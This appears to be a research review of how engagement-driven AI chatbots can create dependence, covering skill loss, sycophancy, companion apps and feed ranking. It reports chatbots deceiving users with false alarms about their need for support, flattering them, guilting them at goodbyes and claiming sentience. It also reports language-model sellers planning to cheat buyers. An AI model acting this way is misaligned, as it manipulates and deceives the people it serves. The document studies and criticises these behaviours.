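None of the skill studies compared an AI trained on engagement with one that was not. They show that people can learn less when AI does their tasks, but not that a metric led the AI to do those tasks. Shen and Tamkin's assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI reportedly trained partly on users' choices between responses. The assistant might well have written complete solutions without that training, since people ask for them. Developers train polyp detectors to find polyps, so if the Polish doctors lost skill, a reward for engagement did not cause it.

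A metric may matter more when a company tries to prevent the loss of skill or judgement. GPT Tutor protected learning by withholding answers, but a student who wants to finish their homework may prefer the plain chatbot. If enough students did, an A/B test judged on return visits would favour the version that taught them less.

A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same assistant, one of them trained to win return visits, and measure after several months what each group could do without AI. Fan proposes a similar study in which researchers would link usage records to independent tests, with users' consent, and vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. Fan also says that nobody has yet shown AI eroding skills across a whole population.

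### Calculators, maps and other tools

People have always handed skills to tools, and they have mostly gained by it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of steering by the stars, which few travellers regret being unable to do. They argue that losing a skill isn't disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. People who need satellites to navigate can still decide where to go. Being unable to decide whether to leave a partner without asking a chatbot is a more serious loss, because that decision depends on a person's own values.

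Losing a practical skill can also be dangerous if the tool might fail when it matters. A walker whose phone dies can usually ask the way, but a pilot must be able to take over from the autopilot at once. Fortune's (2025) report on the Polish study mentioned earlier evidence from aviation of professionals relying on automation at the expense of safety. The loss also matters more when the tool makes mistakes that the user can no longer catch. A calculator is so rarely wrong that its owner loses little by being unable to check it, but a programmer who can't find bugs has no good way to tell when the AI's code is faulty.

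The harm from relying on AI for a skill also depends on the user's age and ambitions. An adult who has finished with algebra can safely leave fractions to a machine, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that a child who never masters fractions may be unable to learn algebra.

By these standards, much of what people hand to AI is harmless. But a chatbot, unlike a calculator, can change in response to how people use it. A calculator works the same way whether or not its owner has forgotten long division. If a company trains a chatbot on return visits, or uses them to choose which version to release, each visit from a user who can no longer manage alone counts in favour of whatever made that user dependent.

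## Dependence through more help and praise than the user needs

A chatbot can lead people to use it more, even if they lose no skill, by convincing them that they need more help than they do. Economists have long studied this problem in doctors, mechanics and other sellers who also tell customers what to buy. A driver whose car makes a strange noise asks a mechanic what is wrong, then pays the same mechanic to fix it. If the mechanic replaces the engine when an adjustment would have been enough, the noise stops and the driver may never learn that the replacement was unnecessary.

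### Sellers who diagnose the need

Repairs like this are credence goods, a category Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines them as goods and services where the seller knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. Afterwards the buyer can tell whether the problem is gone, but not whether something cheaper would have solved it.

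Such a sale can go wrong in several ways, and each has a counterpart in AI assistants.

| Problem | At a garage | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Overtreatment | The mechanic fits a new cooler when a gasket would do | The user gets a long report when a sentence would do |
| Undertreatment | The mechanic fits a gasket when the car needs a new cooler | The answer leaves out half of what matters, so the user has to come back |
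| Overcharging | The mechanic fits a gasket and bills for a cooler | The provider bills for more tokens than the model produced |

How a dishonest seller cheats depends on what the buyer can check. If the driver pays only when the car works but can't see the repair, the mechanic earns the most by making the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one. If the driver asks to keep the replaced parts, false billing becomes harder, and the mechanic may earn more by carrying out the unnecessary repair instead.

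In medicine, overtreatment is usually called supplier-induced demand, where doctors raise their income by recommending more care than they think the patient needs. *Competition and physician-induced demand in a healthcare market with regulated price* describes the evidence for it as mixed. One study found about 3% more operations where there were 10% more surgeons per person, but surgeons may move to places where more people need surgery. *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* points out that most studies rely on aggregate data such as hospital records, which can't show why a doctor recommended a treatment.

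A more informative comparison is between patients who can judge the advice and patients who can't. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) found that doctors who give birth are about 10% less likely than other patients to have a caesarean. Their choice of provider explains only a quarter of this gap. Financial incentives affected how other patients were treated but had little effect on how doctors were treated as patients.

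Field experiments can test the advice directly. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes one in which a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The researchers classed every recommendation as fraud, although some dentists may have made honest mistakes. In a study of taxis, about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour.

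Sellers don't always have a reason to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can lead to prices at which every repair earns the same profit. A mechanic who makes as much from replacing a gasket as from replacing a cooler has nothing to gain by recommending the wrong one. This result requires, among other conditions, that buyers are alike, stay with the seller who made the diagnosis, and can see which repair they got.

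Awarding a point for every message breaks the equal-profit rule, because a problem that takes ten messages earns the assistant ten times as many points as a problem that takes one. Training can then favour needless background, a twelve-step plan where three steps would do, or another round of revisions.

### Paying for length

A subscriber pays the same fee for a short answer as for a long one, but the long one costs more to produce. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore has a financial reason to keep answers short, even though it wants people to come back often. Its product seems more likely to give users too much praise or contact than overly long answers, unless the company also trains on ratings that favour length. Meta found that predicted thumbs ratings favoured longer answers.

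Businesses that build on a language model often pay per token, so longer text costs them more. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and a provider who reports a split with more tokens can charge more for the same words. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) gives an algorithm that lets a provider overcharge significantly without raising suspicion, even if the provider has to be open about how the model generates text. The paper proposes charging per character instead, because customers can count characters themselves.

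Charging per character doesn't protect customers if the text is longer than it needs to be. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests five ways a provider could secretly make a model produce longer output. All five substantially increased the amount of output the customer would pay for, while the output remained about as useful for the task. Even when customers can check the bill, a provider can still earn more by doing unnecessary work, as a garage can.

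The paper also describes a test in which customers add their own request that normally makes answers longer. If the provider has already lengthened the output, the request has less effect than usual. Both papers show what a dishonest provider could do, not that any provider does it. A model may also write long answers because its training favoured thorough ones.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested language models as sellers in market games. Each buyer had a large or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. An expensive treatment fixed both kinds of problem, and a cheap one fixed only the small kind. The language models consistently planned to cheat buyers, but did so less when Erlei included concern for others in their objective. When both buyers and sellers were language models and sellers weren't liable for bad results, no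 sales succeeded because sellers set aggressive prices and buyers stayed away.

The cheating was often undertreatment, so these games aren't evidence that language models tend to give too much help, but they do suggest that buyers have good reason to care about a model's objective. In some rounds, human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. When buyers could see that choice, sellers who chose objectives that included other people's interests won much of the business, and the market worked very well. When buyers couldn't see it, the improvement disappeared. People who use a chatbot usually can't see its objective either, since they don't know whether return visits counted in its training.

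### When a chatbot overstates the need for support

In *Sweet Little Lies*, Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) model a chatbot for emotional support that can tell users they are in a worse state than they are. The chatbot can detect whether users need support, but users are unsure themselves and rely partly on what it says. The developer wants as many users as possible to keep talking.

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the user really needs support, and let *x* be the user's threshold, meaning how likely the need must seem before they engage. If *p* is below *x*, a user who hears nothing from the chatbot stays away. The developer's best strategy is to raise the alarm in every case of real need and in some of the others:

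share of false alarms among users without need = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *x*) ÷ *x*]

share of all users who engage = *p* ÷ *x*

Suppose that 20 of every 100 users need support, and that users engage if they think the chance that they need it is at least 50%. The chatbot tells all 20 that they need support, and also tells 20 of the 80 who don't, which is a false-alarm rate of 25%. Half of the 40 people who get the message do need support, which is just enough for them to engage. One more false alarm would push the chance below 50%, and then nobody would engage.

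In this example, users get 0.5 points for engaging when they need support or staying away when they don't, and nothing otherwise.

| What the chatbot tells users | Users who engage | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.4 |
| Always the truth | 20% | 0.5 |
| The truth, plus false alarms for a quarter of those without need | 40% | 0.4 |

In Pahuja and colleagues' model, a deceptive chatbot gets twice as much engagement as an honest one but gives users a fifth less value. They conclude that deception increases engagement without making users worse off because they compare the deceptive chatbot with a silent one. They treat honest messages as if they also led nobody to engage, although under the model's rules a user would respond to a truthful alarm. The chatbot's knowledge of who needs help could have benefited users, but with deception the developer captures the whole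 benefit.

The model also assumes that users know how often the chatbot raises false alarms and discount its messages accordingly. If they believed every alarm, the developer could alert all 100 of them and all would engage. The average value would then fall to 0.1, far below what users would get if the chatbot stayed silent. Real people probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

Scepticism protects users in this model. If their threshold is 80% instead of 50%, the chatbot can raise only 5 false alarms among the 80 people who are fine and still be believed. Pahuja and colleagues also argue that users who have some sense of their own state are harder to mislead. Both results suggest that the people most at risk are those who doubt their own judgement and trust the chatbot's.

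The model can't show dependence developing because each user in it makes only one decision. Pahuja and colleagues mention that people may lose trust if they discover the deception. But someone who hears every week that they are struggling may instead start to believe it, and once their own estimate of the need passes 50%, they will engage without any alarm. The chatbot would then have created a need, at least in the user's mind. No experiment has tested this model, but its logic applies to any assistant that also judges how much help someone needs, such as one that always finds another weakness in an essay.

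### What praise does to people in a conflict

Praise can also exceed what a user needs, if they ask for advice and get approval instead. It is harder to notice when a chatbot calmly takes the user's side in a quarrel than when it gives absurd compliments, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often language models endorse users' actions. They gave 11 models requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the Reddit posts, where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

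In responses that clearly approved or disapproved, the models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. A typical model took a clear side on about 1,430 of the 6,560 descriptions, so it openly endorsed around a tenth of the whole set.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in one of four conflicts, then read a reply that either approved of that person's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others got one that did not.

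The table gives the estimated effect of the approving version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
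| Likely to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants who received approval rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right, 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship, and 13% higher on likelihood of returning to the chatbot. They also trusted the chatbot more. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

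Using a neutral tone and telling users that the adviser is an AI both look like weak remedies. In the first experiment, a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the effect on people's judgement of the conflict, so approval itself seems to matter more than warmth. In the second, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it was from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. Some people described the approving chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and the effect was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective.

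The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies for approval. They therefore can't show how much of the gap came from praise making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. It is also unclear who was at fault in the conflicts participants discussed in the live chat. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

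The last row of the table matters most for a company that chooses versions by return visits, because it suggests that flattery might bring people back. But participants only said what they intended to do after one conversation, and nobody recorded whether they returned. People might tire of a chatbot that always agrees, or stop trusting it when its advice goes badly.

The experiments also don't establish dependence, despite the paper's title. People also trust good products and want to use them again. Approval could create dependence if people who refuse to apologise lose friends and then turn to the chatbot because they have fewer people to talk to. That would take months to observe, but these experiments ended after one session.

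### Features that designers choose and behaviour that training produces

A chatbot that ends its answer by offering more help suggests what the user needs next. A user who asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit may well want help with a letter, but one who asks for the capital of Peru probably doesn't want a table of South American capitals. The rate at which users accept such offers is a poor measure of their value, because an offer can make users want help they wouldn't otherwise have wanted. A better test would be to withhold the offers from a random group of users, see how many ask for the same help anyway, and later ask both groups whether they got what they came for.

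The same problem arises when a chatbot messages the user first. A reminder the user asked for is useful, but a message asking why they haven't been in touch is more than most people need, and any reply to it counts as engagement.

Either habit can come from a designer's decision or from training. A designer may have written an instruction to end every answer with an offer, or a rule that sends a message after the user has been inactive for three days. Someone can find and delete that instruction or rule. If a model learned the habit because offers got more replies, there is no rule to delete, and the developers have to change the reward and retrain the model. Both causes can also be present, as when designers decide that the app may send the first message but leave the content and recipients to a model rewarded for getting replies.

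Observing a behaviour isn't enough to identify its cause. Meta's training on heart reactions made its chatbot ask fewer questions, so a chatbot's constant questions aren't necessarily a result of engagement training. Developers can look for the cause by removing any instruction that encourages the behaviour and seeing whether it persists, or by comparing the same model before and after training on user reactions, but outsiders can rarely run either test.

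*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test with a "user retention" category, doesn't settle the matter. It used 660 prompts to try to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour in 14 language models. The user-retention prompts ask for friendship or emotional support. In one, a person who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to says they could use a friend. Other language models then judged whether the response tried to foster a sense of friendship.

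On average, the 14 models did so in 77% of cases, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current products. The score is also hard to interpret, because a kind reply to a lonely person who asked for one may be what they needed. DarkBench doesn't measure whether users come back, whether a model adds unnecessary offers, or how it responds when someone tries to leave. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that apps that send notifications might nag users in ways the test doesn't cover.

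DarkBench found sycophancy in only 13% of cases, which seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, but its sycophancy prompts mostly test for agreement with conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat. A model can reject these beliefs and still tell users that they were right to shout at their sister. A company that tests only for agreement with false claims could therefore miss the kind of approval that made people in the experiments want to return.

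Kran and colleagues also write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their test records what models say, so it can't show whether anyone designed them to say it. A model may rank its maker's products first because of an instruction, because of the text it was trained on, or because users rewarded confident recommendations.

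## Dependence through emotional attachment

People can also come to need a chatbot because they are fond of it. They look forward to talking to it and miss it when it's gone, even if they have lost no skills by using it and it has never exaggerated how much help they need. This attachment becomes dependence if the chatbot crowds out other company, or if people want it more and more while getting less from it. Attachment alone isn't dependence, since people feel the same way about their friends.

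Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that a third of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and about 4% did so daily. Most people who used AI this way turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so attachment is a concern for the makers of those chatbots as well as the makers of companion apps.

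### A companion judged by how long people talked

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion with the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl. By 2018 it had 660 million users in five countries. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, explain that the team judged it by its number of active users and by conversation-turns per session, or CPS:

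CPS = total conversation turns ÷ number of sessions

The first version of XiaoIce averaged 5 conversation turns per session (CPS). By 2016 the average was 23, compared with 9 in the team's own study of conversations between people. The paper describes CPS as the reward that XiaoIce should maximise, though engineers did much of the optimisation by trial and error, adding nearly one new skill a week.

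If a user has a 10-turn conversation with the chatbot on each of three evenings, CPS is 10. If the same 30 turns take place in one sitting, CPS is 30. CPS therefore rewards a chatbot for putting off the end of a conversation, even when the user talks no more overall.

Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could game this measure, for instance by repeatedly asking what the user meant. They argued that averaging over one to six months prevents most gaming, because bored users would leave. But a user who leaves has no more sessions, so they drop out of the average instead of pulling it down. The loss would show up only in the number of active users.

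In one published conversation, a user worn out by waiting for a late train says good night, and XiaoIce replies, "But I am not sleepy yet." It then suggests that they both go to bed, but the conversation continues for about 30 more turns. Zhou and colleagues present this as an example of empathy, since the user had recently been through a break-up and seemed more confident by the end. She may well have been glad of the company, but the conversation would have scored well on CPS either way.

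The longest recorded session with the chatbot XiaoIce lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, the same number as in 311 average sessions. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) cites long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. Later that year, Zhou and colleagues were more cautious, reporting a 30-minute limit on sessions to protect users' health and warning that people who chatted for a very long time "might become addicted".

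### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps have a chance to prolong a conversation when the user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three collections of real conversations, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and longer ones were more likely to include one.

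They then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used emotional appeals to keep the user from leaving, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer without them. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never did this.

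The audit can't show why the chatbots behaved this way. Training on engagement is one possible cause, but Chai, which has trained its chatbots on whether users keep writing, had the lowest rate of the five. Another possible cause is that users write many of the characters on these apps, and some may want a clingy one.

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

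| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 s | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 s | 3.60 | 43 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 s | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 s | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 s | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 s | 0.93 | 70 |

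All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, but enjoyment did not explain the difference. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when the reply hinted at something more to hear. Anger helped explain the extra messages, some of which were complaints. Guilt explained nothing, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to form much of a bond. These explanations rely on how people said they had felt, so they are less certain than the differences in time. However, a further experiment with 1,160 people supports them. The curiosity hook raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

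Many people stayed out of politeness. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, and in three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

The last column of the table suggests that a company running A/B tests for long enough might drop guilt and coercion, because they put people off. It would probably keep the curiosity hook, which gained the most time and didn't make people more inclined to quit. However, participants in that experiment read only a single imagined exchange, and real users might tire of the hook after seeing it repeatedly.

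The experiments show that a product can lengthen conversations without making them any more enjoyable, as the model of moreish content predicts. The increase was a minute or so, which doesn't amount to dependence.

### Chat logs from people who became deluded

Some people have talked to chatbots for months and come to believe, for example, that the chatbot was conscious or that together they had discovered faster-than-light travel. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Many of these people would be among a company's most engaged users by message count alone.

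The team defined 28 features of messages, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient, and had a language model label every message. They then used each feature to predict how many messages remained in a conversation, controlling for how far into the conversation the message came. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

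Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, although they write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations. Romantic messages could predict long conversations without prolonging them. For example, a user might ask quick practical questions at work and have long romantic role-plays in the evening, and removing the romantic messages might not shorten the evening conversations at all. Feeling close to the chatbot may also lead a user both to declare love and to talk for longer.

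The sample is also highly selected. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study had no comparison group of people who flirted with a chatbot and came to no harm, so the logs can't show how risky such conversations are. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters on only 78% of the messages they checked. The paper also reports in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest and in another that 15 did.

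The logs show that a chatbot can readily go along with a user's feelings. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This doesn't prove that the user's message prompted the response, because both messages may have been part of a romance already under way.

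### Trials with ChatGPT

Researchers can separate a chatbot's effects from differences between its users by randomly assigning people to different versions. In the OpenAI and MIT study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and was told to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

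People used the engaging voice most, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. For a given amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text, which does not fit the idea that a more engaging product creates more dependence. The largest difference was 0.11 points on a five-point scale, for emotional dependence with the engaging voice. At high levels of use, the advantages of voice faded, and some outcomes became worse with the neutral voice than with text.

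These comparisons are harder to interpret because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, so comparisons between people with equal use are no longer fully randomized. The team also first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any dependence that had already formed. Scores were low at that point, averaging 1.45 out of 5.

The better-known result is that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much to chat beyond the five-minute minimum. The analysis controlled for how lonely participants were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less, but no group went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

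### A chatbot tuned to seek relationships

Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial that varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They built a steering vector, which is a set of numbers that shifts a language model's internal activity in a chosen direction:

adjusted activity = ordinary activity + *λ* × steering vector

When *λ* is positive, the model becomes warmer, talks about feelings and experiences as if it had them, and expresses interest in building a relationship. When *λ* is negative, it becomes cold and formal. The team made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, with *λ* ranging from −1 to 1, and randomly assigned each of the 2,028 British adults to one. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

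The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the chatbot was | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
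| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

Participants stayed attached to the relationship-seeking chatbots even as the chatbots' appeal faded. Their sadness at parting rose over the month for every version, and faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Over the same period, they felt less and less understood. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be an ordinary response to an ending. People who had only one conversation showed no clear increase in their wish for AI companionship a month later.

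Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder about parting from it, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. But the trend in sadness rests on four weekly ratings per person, and growing a little sadder is much less serious than being unable to stop using the chatbot.

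A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot neither measurably harmed nor improved people's emotional or social health. At the end, 44% of participants accepted an offer to say goodbye to the chatbot, and its style did not clearly affect whether they accepted. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because the political conversations helped people. In a non-randomised comparison with people who had a single conversation, those who discussed politics for a month improved, while those who discussed emotional topics stayed about the same.

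The trial fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so it can't show whether a relationship-seeking version would bring them back more often. A moderately relationship-seeking version, with *λ* at 0.5, scored highest both for how engaging people found it and for how attached they became. This suggests that a company training its chatbot on people's ratings, only to make it more engaging, could end up with the version that creates the most attachment. The team estimates that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28. Longer tests would weaken people's preference for relationship-seeking versions but not reverse it, since people still rated those versions more engaging after 20 sessions.

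The two trials' results seem to conflict on whether an engaging manner creates attachment. One possible reason is that OpenAI's engaging voice was livelier than the default but, unlike Kirk and colleagues' chatbots, did not claim to have lived through things. The trials also measured attachment differently, and only Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent.

### Company that people can't get elsewhere

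Many people say that talking to a chatbot helps them. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, though the effect shrank over the weeks. De Freitas and colleagues, who criticise companion apps, cite their own earlier experiments in which AI companions relieved loneliness because people felt heard. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Companion chatbots may behave differently, though, because they are designed to keep people company rather than treat them.

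For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants valued having someone to talk to at any hour, at little cost and without feeling judged, and some said the chatbot helped them put their feelings into words. Most had begun with practical tasks and drifted into personal subjects without noticing.

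Their difficulties usually came before their reliance on the chatbot. Some had lost their therapist when they moved or could no longer afford one, and others worried about wearing out their friends. One participant wished they could talk things through with a person instead of a bot. For people in this position, heavy use may be a sensible response to having few alternatives.

Some participants also found the chatbot hard to leave. One told it to stop asking questions, and it still sent a final message saying it wouldn't bother them any more. Another had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT and sometimes talked to it for hours. He described something like withdrawal when he cut back, and was distressed when OpenAI's changes altered the companion's personality.

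Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies optimise chatbots for engagement, and that this deepens the reliance of people who have nowhere else to go. The argument is plausible, but their interviews can't show that companies optimise for engagement, because the researchers did not examine how any company trains its models or compare chatbots with different training. The interviews support the claim about reliance only as the participants' own impression. The sample is also small and self-selected, and the participants may be unusually reflective about their chatbot use.

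*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Where the type was clear, it falls into three groups:

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 entries): people become absorbed in fictional worlds, often after a history of excessive daydreaming.
- **Pseudosocial companionship** (86 entries): people treat the chatbot as a friend or partner, often because they are lonely.
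- **Epistemic rabbit holes** (13 entries): people can't stop asking questions.

Emotional attachment to the chatbot is only one of the things people find hard to give up. The most common symptom overall was that the chatbot dominated people's thoughts, and some described failed attempts to quit or neglected schoolwork. Shen and colleagues trace the appeal to getting exactly what one wants with almost no effort. That would be a strength in most products, and it can be explained without engagement metrics.

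Some design choices look like attempts to keep users from leaving. When users tried to delete a Character.AI account, a message warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared". A person presumably wrote that message, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions than anything a chatbot generates, but it doesn't show how the company trained its models.

These posts can't show that chatbots caused anyone's addiction, or how common addiction is, since people who use chatbots without trouble have little reason to post about it. Even if loneliness came first, chatbots could still do harm. A lonely person may turn to a chatbot, see friends less and become lonelier still. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people for much longer than a month, with some of them going without a chatbot.

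The accounts of recovery fit the idea that people were using chatbots to meet a need they already had. Trying to break the habit helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Among people who used chatbots for roleplay, nearly all who replaced the roleplay with writing, games or other hobbies said that this helped. All four people with a pseudosocial attachment who tried spending more time with others found that it worked, but none of the three roleplayers who tried it did. These numbers are tiny. Still, if a chatbot helped a lonely user make friends, the user might well stop coming back, and a company that judged the chatbot by retention would count that as a failure.

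## How rewarding replies and reactions produces conflict

Someone who sees a post calling all cyclists selfish may spend ten minutes arguing in the replies, and a metric that counts replies records the argument as a success. Most of the evidence about this comes from social media feeds, which have rewarded replies for years, and there is much less about chatbots.

### What a reply is worth

A feed ranks posts by adding up predicted actions, each multiplied by a weight. In spring 2023, Twitter published the weights it was using. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that no major platform had done this before. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the formula.

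Suppose the feed has to put two posts in order, and only likes and replies count. The percentages here are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Points from likes | Points from replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a rescued dog | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Insult to cyclists | 4% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The insult scores 3.6 times as high as the photo, although fewer than half as many people would like it. The score would be the same if the 3% of readers who reply were going to thank the author, because the formula doesn't include the content of replies. To score grateful and angry replies differently, Twitter would have had to predict the tone of a reply as well as its likelihood.

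Likes are far more common than replies, so replies need a larger weight to affect the score at all. The weights therefore don't necessarily mean that Twitter valued a reply 27 times as much as a like. For the dog photo, the two actions contribute similar amounts, which looks like a reasonable balance. But posts that start arguments can attract replies at an unusually high rate, and the large weight multiplies that difference in the score.

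The formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as marking a tweet "not interested". Narayanan welcomed this because it let people improve their own feeds with a little effort. But it helps only those who use it. If someone replies to an infuriating post without marking it "not interested", the ranking system has only the reply to learn from.

### X's later changes

Twitter became X in July 2023. In January 2026 the company published code for a newer system, which uses a model based on the chatbot Grok to predict each user's reactions, as described in heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The system still multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. A much larger release in August 2026 included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

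*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code, reports about sixty predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has a weight of 5. With these weights, the dog photo would score 0.075 and the insult 0.17, so the insult would score 2.3 times as high as the photo, down from 3.6 times.

The same month, a team led by Ziv Epstein published a study of 715 American X users in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team asked the users about their values in autumn 2024 and compared posts in their algorithmic "For You" feed with posts from accounts they followed. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them.

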